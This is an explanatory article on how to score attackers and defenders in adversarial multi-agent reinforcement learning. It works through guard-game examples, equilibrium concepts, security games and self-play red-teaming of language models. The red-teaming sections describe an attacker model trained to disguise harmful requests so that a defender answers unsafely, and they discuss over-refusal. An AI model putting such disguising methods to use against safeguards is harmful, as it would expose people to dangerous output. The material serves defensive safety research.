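# Zero-Sum and General-Sum Scoring in Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

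## Learning agents that compete, and the two ways to score them

Adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning trains two or more computer programs that learn from scores, where at least one, the attacker, tries to make another, the defender, fail. The defender tries to do its task well despite the attacker. Researchers use this method with simulated robots and traffic, and with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

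When an attacker and a defender train against each other, the designer has to define a score for each. The simplest rule is zero-sum, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the two scores always cancel. In a general-sum game, each side has its own objective, and both can do well or badly together. The choice of scoring affects which attacks the attacker learns to make, and therefore which attacks the defender learns to withstand.

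### How a program learns from a score

An agent is a program that observes a situation and picks an action using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number the designer assigned to what happened. Murphy (2024) states in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

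Nobody shows the agent the right action. It tries things, collects rewards and adjusts. Policy-gradient methods make the adjustment directly on the network's parameters, the many numbers inside it that determine its output. In the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode from start to finish and then, for each step $k$, changes its parameters $\theta$ like this (leaving out the discounting of later rewards):

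$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability the policy gave to action $a_k$ in situation $s_k$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. $G_k$ is the return, the sum of the rewards from step $k$ to the end of the episode, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The update makes actions more likely if a high return followed them and less likely if a bad one did.

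If every reward in a task is positive, this rule pushes up the probability of every action the agent tries, good or bad, by different amounts. Programmers therefore usually subtract a baseline from $G_k$, typically the return the agent expects from that situation. An action then becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. Murphy's reason for the baseline is that it reduces noise in the estimate.

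### Two learners in one environment

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes an environment that follows fixed rules. A second learner breaks this assumption because its behaviour changes as it trains. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed a model that allows for more than one learner. A Markov game has a set of states, and each agent has its own set of actions and reward function. At every step all the agents act, and the current state and their actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor below 1 per step. The model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when there is only one agent, and to a table of payoffs when there are two agents and a single state.

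If all but one of the players keep to fixed strategies that depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces a standard single-agent decision problem (Neyman, *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*). A policy that scores highest in that problem is a best response to the other players' fixed strategies. Much of adversarial training consists of repeatedly approximating best responses to opponents that keep changing.

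### The guard game, with its payoffs added up

In a game small enough to work out by hand, an attacker strikes one of two targets, A or B, while a defender guards one of them, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The defender loses nothing if it guards the target the attacker strikes. Otherwise, it loses 4 if the attacker strikes A and 1 if the attacker strikes B.

These rules don't specify the attacker's reward, so the designer has to choose it. The designer can give the attacker whatever the defender loses. We call this attacker the saboteur. Alternatively, the designer can base the reward on what a particular attacker wants. For example, a thief might get 3 for a successful strike at B and only 1 for one at A, because most of what it can sell is at B.

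| Attacker strikes | Defender guards | Defender's payoff | Saboteur's payoff | Sum | Thief's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | −4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the saboteur, the two payoffs add up to zero in every row, so the game is zero-sum. With the thief, the payoffs in two rows don't add up to zero, so the game is general-sum. Strictly, the payoffs in a general-sum game can have any sum, so zero-sum games are a special case.

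Suppose the two attackers face the same defender, which guards each target half the time. The saboteur expects 2 from striking A and 0.5 from striking B, so its best response is to strike A. The thief expects 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, so its best response is to strike B. A defender learning against the saboteur will therefore start to guard A more often. Against the thief, it will start to guard B more often, leaving A, the expensive target, open more often.

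Nor can the defender settle on one target for good. If it always guards A, it loses 1 to every attacker that has noticed. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give everyday cases of such deliberate randomness: an inspector who audits at random, a poker player who sometimes bluffs. (Against the saboteur the right mixture turns out to be guarding A four times in five.)

### Where the theory came from

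Mathematicians solved the zero-sum case first. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that when two players have finitely many strategies and may randomise, the most one can guarantee itself equals the least the other can hold it to. Émile Borel had tried and failed to prove this, and had come to doubt it, according to Forgó (2004) in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, dropped the zero-sum condition and showed that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, let the players' choices change the situation, and proved that zero-sum games of this kind have a value when players discount the future. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*,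 credit Shapley with the first general model of dynamic games. Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning in 1994, under the name of Markov games, but treated only two players with opposed goals, conceding that this left out cooperation. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls wanting to cover general-sum games too but having nothing concrete by the deadline. After several more papers on the subject, Littman still found it "not really clear" that anyone could meaningfully solve the general-sum case.

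### What an adversary is good for

Littman's 1994 paper also includes a small experiment that shows why it is useful to train an opponent. In a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid, one player learned against an opponent that moved at random. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth. The learned policy won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger solely to beat it, and the policy won no games against the challenger. Ordinary Q-learning settles on one fixed move for each situation, and in this game every fixed plan of attack has a perfect defence, which a random opponent will rarely find.

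An adversary finds failures that ordinary testing misses. Training against one can also make a policy more robust, but the same experiment shows that a learning opponent alone is not enough. A second Q-learner, which had trained against another Q-learner, also lost every game to its challenger. The policies that held up best came from minimax-Q, Littman's variant of Q-learning, in which the learner picks the mixture of actions with the best worst-case outcome. They won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them. In theory they should have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged.

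Adversaries can also help other agents learn. In what Murphy calls setter-solver problems, one agent designs tasks and the other tries to solve them. The setter makes the tasks harder as the solver improves, so nobody has to write a curriculum by hand.

### Training a language model against an attacker

A language model fits the same scheme. The model is the policy, and each action is the next token, a word or part of one. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as the actions within a sentence, and sentences as the actions in a dialogue between attacker and defender.

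Developers want safety training to produce a model that declines dangerous requests and answers the rest, however people phrase them. Usually, testers look for requests that get past a finished model, developers retrain the model on what the testers found, and the two steps repeat. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that this approach fits attackers to weaknesses that no longer exist and keeps the defender behind the attacker, so they train the attacker and defender together.

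Each round of the game starts from a seed request, which is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed and is supposed to keep its intent while disguising it, so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request. A judge, also a trained model, then classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The designers turn these verdicts into rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the policy for both roles. A single model plays both roles, which is a separate design decision. The underlying objective is zero-sum. Each exchange gets a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower.

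If every request were harmful, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and nobody would want to use it. The harmless seeds prevent this because the defender loses points for refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

Training both sides also matters for the attacker. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed target devoted 54.7% of its attacks to stealing and another 23.1% to killing. This is mode collapse, in which the attacker converges on one or a few kinds of attack. Once an attack works against a fixed defender, training gives the attacker no incentive to find other kinds, and a defender retrained on such attacks would learn little about the kinds the attacker never tried.

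### Why the scoring is open to choice

Zero-sum scoring is appealing because the designer writes only one score and gives the attacker its negative. The designer does not need to know what attackers want, because the attacker represents the worst case. If training reaches the solution, von Neumann's theorem guarantees the defender a minimum expected score against any opponent.

Real conflicts are seldom zero-sum. Attacks take money and time, and the attacker may get caught, so an attack can leave both sides worse off. Attackers also have particular goals, as the thief does, and may pass up the attack that would hurt the defender most. In Liu and colleagues' zero-sum game, the attacker scores when it provokes the defender into refusing a harmless request. A person trying to misuse a chatbot would gain nothing from that refusal. The reward makes sense for teaching the defender not to over-refuse,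 but it would be a poor description of the people who attack chatbots. A designer may therefore need to score the same attacker differently depending on whether the goal is to predict attacks or to strengthen a defender.

General-sum scoring also has a drawback, because someone has to know or guess what the attacker wants. Suppose the defender in the guard game has trained against the thief and now guards B three times out of four. If the next attacker is a saboteur that strikes A, the defender loses 3 per strike on average, compared with 2 if it had guarded each target half the time.

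An adversary can also serve as a teacher by setting tasks for another agent, the solver. If the setter earns whatever the solver loses, it does best by setting impossible tasks, from which the solver learns nothing. To get tasks that are hard but solvable, the designer has to give the setter a different objective.

A chatbot spends most of its time on people who are not attacking it, and a score that covers only the contest doesn't measure how well it serves them. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on the game reward alone were safe and rarely refused harmless requests, but could get worse at open-ended conversation. They offset this by also training the models on example answers, outside the game. The designer could also add helpfulness to the defender's reward, but the two rewards would then no longer add up to zero unless the attacker lost a point for every point of helpfulness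 the defender gained.

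## Choosing which equilibrium to aim for

When an attacker and a defender train against each other, the designer needs some idea of where the training should end up. Game theory defines several possible endpoints, called equilibria, which differ in who chooses first and what each side knows when it chooses. These differences mostly don't matter to the defender in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game they can change both its policy and how much it loses. A designer who gives the attacker its own objective therefore also has to decide which equilibrium to aim for.

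### When neither side sees the other's policy

Write $u_D(\pi_D, \pi_A)$ for the defender's expected payoff when the defender follows policy $\pi_D$ and the attacker follows $\pi_A$, and $u_A(\pi_D, \pi_A)$ for the attacker's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$ in which neither side gains by changing its policy alone:

$$u_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*) \ge u_D(\pi_D, \pi_A^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u_A(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*) \ge u_A(\pi_D^*, \pi_A) \quad\text{for all } \pi_D, \pi_A$$

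A Nash equilibrium fits two sides that choose at the same time, or at least without seeing each other's policy. To compute its equilibrium policy in advance, each side must know the other's payoffs as well as its own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines the equilibrium in reinforcement learning terms. Each agent has already solved the single-agent problem created by the other's fixed policy, so another round of improvement changes nothing.

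A defender can also decline to predict the attacker at all and look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$v = \max_{\pi_D} \min_{\pi_A} u_D(\pi_D, \pi_A)$$

The defender needs to know only its own payoffs to compute its maximin value $v$, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the attacker does. In a zero-sum game, $v$ is also the minimax value. Von Neumann's theorem shows that the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped in such a game, so neither side loses anything by revealing its policy first.

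In the guard game from the previous section, the defender loses 4 if the attacker strikes A when it is unguarded and 1 if it strikes B when it is unguarded. Suppose the defender guards A with probability $p$. The saboteur, which earns whatever the defender loses, expects $4(1-p)$ from striking A and $p$ from striking B. The defender's worst case is the larger of these, which is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.8$. The defender then expects to lose 0.8 whichever target the saboteur strikes.

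Now suppose the saboteur strikes A with probability $q$. The defender loses $1-q$ on average if it guards A and $4q$ if it guards B. The saboteur does best by making these equal, at $q = 0.2$, which again gives an expected loss of 0.8. Either player can therefore guarantee itself an expected result no worse than 0.8, even if it has to announce its mixture first.

Now the saboteur is replaced by a trespasser, which is rewarded only for getting through. It earns 1 for a successful strike on either target and nothing if the defender is there. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender's mixture must leave the trespasser indifferent between the targets, since otherwise the trespasser would strike only one of them and the defender would move there. That requires $1-p = p$, so the defender guards A half the time. The trespasser's mixture must also leave the defender indifferent. The defender's losses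 for each outcome haven't changed, so $q$ is still 0.2 and the defender still loses 0.8.

Each side's equilibrium mixture thus depends on the other side's payoffs. The defender now leaves A, its more valuable target, open half the time, although it values A as much as before. It loses only 0.8 because the trespasser strikes A one time in five. But the trespasser earns the same from either target, so it has no particular reason to keep to that mixture. If it always strikes A, this defender loses 2.0, while one that had prepared for the saboteur would still lose 0.8.

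### When the defender has to commit first

A police force patrols an airport for months while anyone can watch, and a company releases a chatbot that anyone can probe. In both cases the defender chooses its policy first and the attacker responds to it. The matching solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium:

$$\pi_D^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_D} \; u_D\big(\pi_D, \mathrm{BR}_A(\pi_D)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}_A(\pi_D)$ is the attacker's best response to the policy it observes. The usual version, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, also assumes that an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in the Stackelberg model the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to see the defender's policy. In the Nash model the attacker can't see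 the policy and has to work it out from the defender's payoffs, an assumption they consider much harder to justify in practice.

Commitment helps the defender against the trespasser. If the defender guards A slightly more than half the time, B becomes the better target, so the trespasser always strikes B. The defender then loses 1 whenever it is at A, or about 0.5 on average. Knowing the attacker lets the defender steer the attack to the target where it has less to lose. This works even better against the thief from the previous section, which earns 3 at B and only 1 at A. Guarding A slightly more than a quarter of the time is enough to keep the thief at B, and the defender loses about 0.25.

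| Attacker the defender prepares for | How often the Nash defender guards A | Loss at the Nash equilibrium | Loss if the defender commits first | Loss to an attacker that always strikes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur (earns 4 at A, 1 at B) | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trespasser (earns 1 at A, 1 at B) | 0.50 | 0.8 | about 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Thief (earns 1 at A, 3 at B) | 0.25 | 0.8 | about 0.25 | 3.0 |

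The last two columns move in opposite directions. The more the attacker's aims differ from what the defender fears, the more the defender gains by knowing those aims and the more it loses by getting them wrong. A general-sum equilibrium relies on an assumption about what the attacker wants, so it is the better choice when the designer has good evidence about real attackers. A designer who is guessing does better with zero-sum scoring.

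It also matters what exactly the attacker sees. In the security games that Korzhyk and colleagues study, the attacker learns how often the defender guards each target but not where the guard is today. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a stricter order of play between two language models. The leader writes an answer to a prompt. The follower reads that answer and writes a second one, chosen so that a group of models trained to predict human preferences will disagree about which answer is better. The leader minimises the disagreement and the follower maximises it:

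$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x, y)} \big[ u(x, y, y') \big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ and $\omega$ are the leader's and follower's policies, and $u$ is the amount of disagreement. Because the follower's policy $\omega$ takes the actual answer $y$ as an input, the leader can't protect itself by being unpredictable. If the saboteur in the guard game could see where the guard stands each day, mixing would be pointless, and the defender's best policy would be to always guard A and lose 1.

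### When the attacker moves first within an exchange

A chatbot's developer commits to a policy before any attacker arrives, but within a single conversation the attacker goes first and the chatbot sees the message before it answers. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use subgame perfect equilibrium for this order of play. The attacker sends a prompt $y_A$, the defender answers with $y_D$, and the two receive rewards $r_A$ and $r_D$. Two conditions define the equilibrium. The first is that the defender's policy earns the highest possible average reward on every prompt:

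$$\pi_D^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)} \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A, y_D)\big] \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A$$

The second is that no other attacker policy would earn a higher average $r_A$ against this defender than $\pi_A^*$ does.

The condition on the defender is stronger than the one in a Nash equilibrium because it applies to every prompt. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender only has to respond well to the prompts that the attacker actually sends. Its response to some other prompt could be terrible, provided the attacker would gain nothing by sending that prompt. That is a poor standard for a chatbot, because the public will send prompts that the training attacker never did. The next section examines the safety guarantee that Wen and colleagues derive from the stronger condition.

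In general-sum games, subgame perfection rules out deterrence by threats the defender would not want to carry out. Suppose a service could discourage attackers by closing an account after one suspicious message, even though closing accounts loses it customers. Once the message has arrived, closing the account only hurts the service, so a subgame perfect defender won't do it, and attackers know that. A defender that can commit in advance to closing accounts may do better. This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, since anything that hurts the attacker helps the defender.

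### What zero-sum games have and general-sum games lack

All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the defender the same payoff, the minimax value, but in general-sum games the payoff can differ between equilibria. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets in which the defender's only equilibrium policy is to always guard the first target. That policy leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets. The defender earns 1 if the attacker always strikes the first target and 2/3 if the attacker strikes it two times in three, and both cases are Nash equilibria.

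Zero-sum equilibria are also interchangeable. If a defender's policy comes from one equilibrium and an attacker's from another, the two still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs. Garrido-Merchán uses the battle of the sexes, a standard game, to show how this can fail in general-sum games. Two people choose between the opera and football. Each earns something only if they go to the same place, and they disagree about which is better. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to football. A player trained for the opera who meets a player trained for football earns nothing. In adversarial training, a defender trained with general-sum scoring may likewise play its part of an equilibrium that its next opponent isn't playing.

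Zero-sum equilibria are easy to compute. In the guard game the defender chooses $p$ and a bound $\ell$ on its loss:

$$\text{minimise } \ell \quad \text{subject to} \quad 4(1-p) \le \ell, \quad p \le \ell, \quad 0 \le p \le 1$$

The objective and constraints are all linear, with one constraint for each attacker action. Larger games produce larger linear programs, which standard software solves quickly. No comparable method is known for general-sum games, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general way to find it.

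Stackelberg equilibria of general-sum games are easier to find than Nash equilibria, provided that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method. For each action the attacker might take, the method finds the best defender policy that makes this action the attacker's best response, then keeps whichever of these policies is best for the defender. The trespasser example requires two small linear programs. For the trespasser to strike B, $p$ must be at least 0.5, and the defender's smallest loss is 0.5. For it to strike A, $p$ can be at most 0.5, and the smallest loss is 2. The defender therefore picks the policy that draws the attack to B. However, Korzhyk and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard when the defender is unsure which of several kinds of attacker it faces, so that case probably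 has no fast general solution either.

Another advantage of zero-sum games concerns what simple learning algorithms can produce. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over pairs of actions $(d, a)$, one for the defender and one for the attacker, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(d,a)\sim\sigma}\big[u_D(d, a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{(d,a)\sim\sigma}\big[u_D(d', a)\big] \quad \text{for every fixed action } d'$$

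and likewise for the attacker. The actions may be correlated, as if both players took instructions from a shared random signal, and a player who wants to deviate has to choose its replacement action before seeing the signal. Garrido-Merchán explains why the concept matters for training. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same opponent play. If both agents' average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A later section takes up whether real training gets that far.

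Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak condition. Garrido-Merchán considers two rock-paper-scissors players who always show the same shape as each other, with each shape coming up a third of the time. Both earn zero, and neither would earn more by always playing any one shape instead, so their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who knew that rock was coming would switch to paper.

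In a two-player zero-sum game the weakness is harmless, provided that the designer extracts each player's marginal, meaning its own frequencies of play. Since the defender can't gain by switching to a fixed action, it already earns at least as much as its best response to the attacker's marginal would, which is at least the minimax value. Since the attacker can't gain by switching either, the defender earns at most what its own marginal would earn against the worst attack, which is at most the minimax value. The defender therefore earns exactly the minimax value, and its marginal guarantees that value against any attacker. The marginals thus form a Nash equilibrium, and the designer can deploy the defender without its training partner.

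General-sum games offer no such assurance. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Both earn 6 if both swerve, and both earn nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. Garrido-Merchán gives a correlated equilibrium in which both swerve half the time and exactly one goes straight otherwise, so they never crash and each earns 5.25 on average. Taken alone, each driver's strategy (the marginal) is to swerve three times in four. If the drivers follow their marginals without the shared signal, they crash one time in sixteen and earn about 5.06 each, and either could raise that to 5.25 by always going straight. An attacker in the real world won't share a random signal with the defender, so the attacker will face the defender's marginal.

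### Games with many steps

These contrasts carry over to Markov games. Shapley's 1953 result for zero-sum games comes with a procedure. The value $V(s)$ of each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big[\, r(s,d,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,d,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $r$ is the defender's reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $\operatorname{val}$ is the minimax value of the table with one entry for each pair of actions $(d,a)$. Start with any guess for $V$, solve the table at every state, put the answers back in and repeat. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single answer. Littman's minimax-Q follows the same recipe with estimates from experience, so the learner doesn't need to know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance.

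Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended the idea to general-sum games with Nash-Q, which solves each state's table for a Nash equilibrium instead of a minimax value. As described above, a table may have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, both learners have to select the same one at every state, and the error no longer has to shrink from one round to the next. Hu and Wellman proved convergence only under strong conditions on every table the learners encounter during training.

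*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the tables of joint actions. Each agent keeps one number per state, its estimate of how well it will do from there, and chooses actions with an algorithm built for payoffs that an opponent may change at will. The agents run independently and need not see each other's actions. Getting within $\epsilon$ of a solution takes on the order of $H^5 S A / \epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has. The paper proves this bound for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but only a coarse correlated equilibrium in general-sum games. Its theorems cover finite sets of states and actions, so they don't extend to a neural network that plays over free text.

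Even a coarse correlated equilibrium can be hard to compute if the designer also wants a simple policy. A stationary Markov policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step, like a network whose only input is the current state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard. This holds even for a rough approximation in a game with two players who take turns and a constant discount factor. In a single-state game, by contrast, a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium easily.

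The proof uses games in which one player controls each state. The other player's action there has no effect, so correlating the players' actions changes nothing, and every coarse correlated equilibrium reduces to a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The same reduction is an advantage in zero-sum games, where Nash equilibria are easy to find.

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, asked whether the hardness came only from this construction. They studied games in which both players affect the rewards but only one determines the next state, so the equilibria need not collapse. The problem is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. A designer who accepts a more complicated solution can avoid the hardness by letting the policy depend on the step number,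 since, as Daskalakis and colleagues point out, working backwards from the last step then finds an equilibrium efficiently. Another option, which Farina and colleagues describe for games with a single controller, is to draw a shared random seed at the start that selects a complete policy for each player. However, an attacker won't take part in such a draw, just as it wouldn't in chicken.

These are worst-case results, and a particular general-sum attack game may be easy. They mean that no general algorithm can efficiently find an equilibrium of the simple kind in every general-sum Markov game, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. Such algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum Markov games.

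### Security games, where the two models often agree

Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games, a family of general-sum games that keep much of the zero-sum structure. A defender with limited resources covers some targets, and an attacker strikes one of them. Covering the target that is attacked always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides may rank the targets differently. Los Angeles airport used a program built on this model, ARMOR, to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals used another, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. Both programs compute a Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that attackers watch the defender before they strike. Korzhyk and colleagues asked what the defender should do if attackers might not watch first.

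Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Nash policies in a security game are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. The defender therefore guards A half the time against the trespasser, because any other split would give the trespasser more than 0.5 at one of the targets. In a zero-sum game, minimizing the attacker's best payoff also minimizes the defender's worst-case loss, but in a security game the two goals can require different policies. In one of their examples, the attacker values three targets equally and the defender doesn't. Covering each target a third of the time minimizes the attacker's best payoff, while covering them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 minimizes the defender's worst-case loss.

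They also proved that Nash equilibria of security games are interchangeable, although the games aren't zero-sum. If a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy. The defender can then commit to its Stackelberg policy whether or not the attacker can observe it. The guard game meets this condition. Against the trespasser, guarding A exactly half the time is both the Nash policy and the strong Stackelberg policy. The difference between losing 0.8 and losing 0.5 comes entirely from what the trespasser does when it is indifferent.

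The condition fails for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give a case in which one resource covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather be attacked at target 1 than at target 2. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender always covers the first pair, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender earns −2. If the defender commits first, it covers the first pair only half the time, which makes target 1 just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender earns 9.5.

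To see how often the two policies differ, they generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings, computed a Stackelberg policy for each game, and checked whether any attacker policy would form a Nash equilibrium with it. With a single attack and one target per resource, one always did, as the theorem requires. When each resource covered a schedule of two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games were exceptions, and the exceptions disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the Stackelberg policy often failed to be a Nash policy, whatever the other settings.

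One of their examples shows why allowing several attacks matters. When the first target is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered, so covering it barely reduces the loss. When either of the other two targets is attacked, the defender loses 3 if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. With two attacks, the Nash defender leaves the first target open and loses 12.5 on average. The Stackelberg defender covers the first target two times in three, which leads the attacker to strike the other two, and loses only 5 on average. If the attacker can't see this policy and plays its Nash mixture, the defender loses about 12.8, slightly more than the Nash defender. Here the possible gain from committing is far larger than the possible loss, though other payoffs could reverse that.

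A security game with only two targets is always strategically zero-sum, meaning that some zero-sum game has the same best responses. In one such game for the trespasser example, a defender at A loses nothing if A is struck and 2.5 if B is struck, while a defender at B loses 4 if A is struck and 1.5 if B is struck. The equilibrium is the same as before, with the defender at A half the time and the attacker at A one time in five. A designer can therefore find the equilibrium with zero-sum methods, but the zero-sum guarantee covers only the losses in the constructed game, and the defender's real loss can still rise from 0.8 to 2.0. Korzhyk and colleagues show that security games with three targets need not be strategically zero-sum.

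### When the attacker chooses imperfectly

The Stackelberg defender that guards A just over half the time relies on the trespasser to notice a tiny difference and always act on it. Rahman and colleagues replace this perfect attacker with one that makes mistakes. It strikes target $j$ with probability

$$\sigma(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ is the attacker's expected payoff from target $j$ and $\lambda$ measures how reliably it picks the better target. At $\lambda = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a perfect best response. A defender that commits to its best policy against such an attacker plays a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium.

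If two targets offer the attacker the same payoff, this formula splits the attacks evenly between them at every value of $\lambda$. In the guard game, a defender that guards A exactly half the time has an expected loss of 0.5 under the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the trespasser chooses B. Its expected loss is 1.25 if the trespasser splits evenly. Moving slightly off the tie helps little, since guarding A 51% of the time still loses about 1.16 when $\lambda = 10$. The best policy against this trespasser is to guard A about 65% of the time, which reduces the loss to about 0.69. Compared with guarding A half the time, that policy loses 0.65 instead of 0.5 to a perfectly rational trespasser, but only 1.4 instead of 2.0 to one that always strikes A.

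Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on a cybersecurity game. A defender places decoys in a network of 8 or 16 machines with real, published vulnerabilities, and an attacker chooses a machine to attack. The larger network contains duplicate machines, which makes ties likely. The researchers computed the quantal policy for six assumed values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50 and tested each version against attackers with each of those values, using both network sizes and two standard ways of scoring the vulnerabilities. The quantal policy beat the ordinary Stackelberg policy in all 144 combinations.

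The quantal policies' advantage over the Stackelberg policy depended on the ties the Stackelberg policy left between machines. In the 16-machine network with the newer vulnerability scores, the calculated Stackelberg value for the defender was −76.92, but the policy earned between −77.41 and −77.45 against imperfect attackers. The quantal policies outperformed it by 0.03 to 0.49 points, at most about 0.6%. With the older scores, the Stackelberg policy left nine machines tied that were worth very different amounts to the defender. The calculated value was −63.1, but the policy earned about −80. A quantal policy computed for $\lambda = 2$ earned −65.5 against the attacker it was designed for.

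Reported improvements ranged from 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the game with different rewards and costs. These percentages are hard to interpret because each variation rescales the payoffs, and a percentage improvement depends on where zero falls on the scale.

The quantal policy also did well against attackers that don't follow the formula. Rahman and colleagues kept the policy computed for $\lambda = 2$ fixed and tested it against 18 attackers, including some with a different kind of random error and some that settled for any target that was good enough. It beat the Stackelberg policy against twelve and effectively tied against two. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, which put all or most of their weight on the single best target, the behaviour that the Stackelberg policy is designed for.

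In every test, the defender was right about the attacker's payoffs, and the experiments varied only how well the attacker pursued them. The results therefore don't measure how much the quantal policy would help a defender that has mistaken a saboteur for a trespasser. In the guard game it helps somewhat, because moving from 50% to 65% brings the defender closer to the 80% that would protect it against any attacker.

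## Checking what the equilibrium guarantees

At a zero-sum equilibrium, the defender is guaranteed a minimum expected score against any opponent. Chatbot developers want a more specific guarantee, that the chatbot never gives an unsafe answer. Two papers prove theorems that derive this guarantee from the minimum score. Both theorems depend on how the judge scores refusals, and one also depends on what the attacker can send and what it is rewarded for. Designers usually add other terms to the rewards, and some of these weaken the guarantee.

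### The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-RedTeam. Write $r(y_A, y_D)$ for the judge's score when the defender answers the prompt $y_A$ with $y_D$. In the zero-sum game behind their theorem, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores at least 0. The theorem states that if the policies $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ form a Nash equilibrium, then

$$r\big(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A$$

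The defender therefore answers every prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

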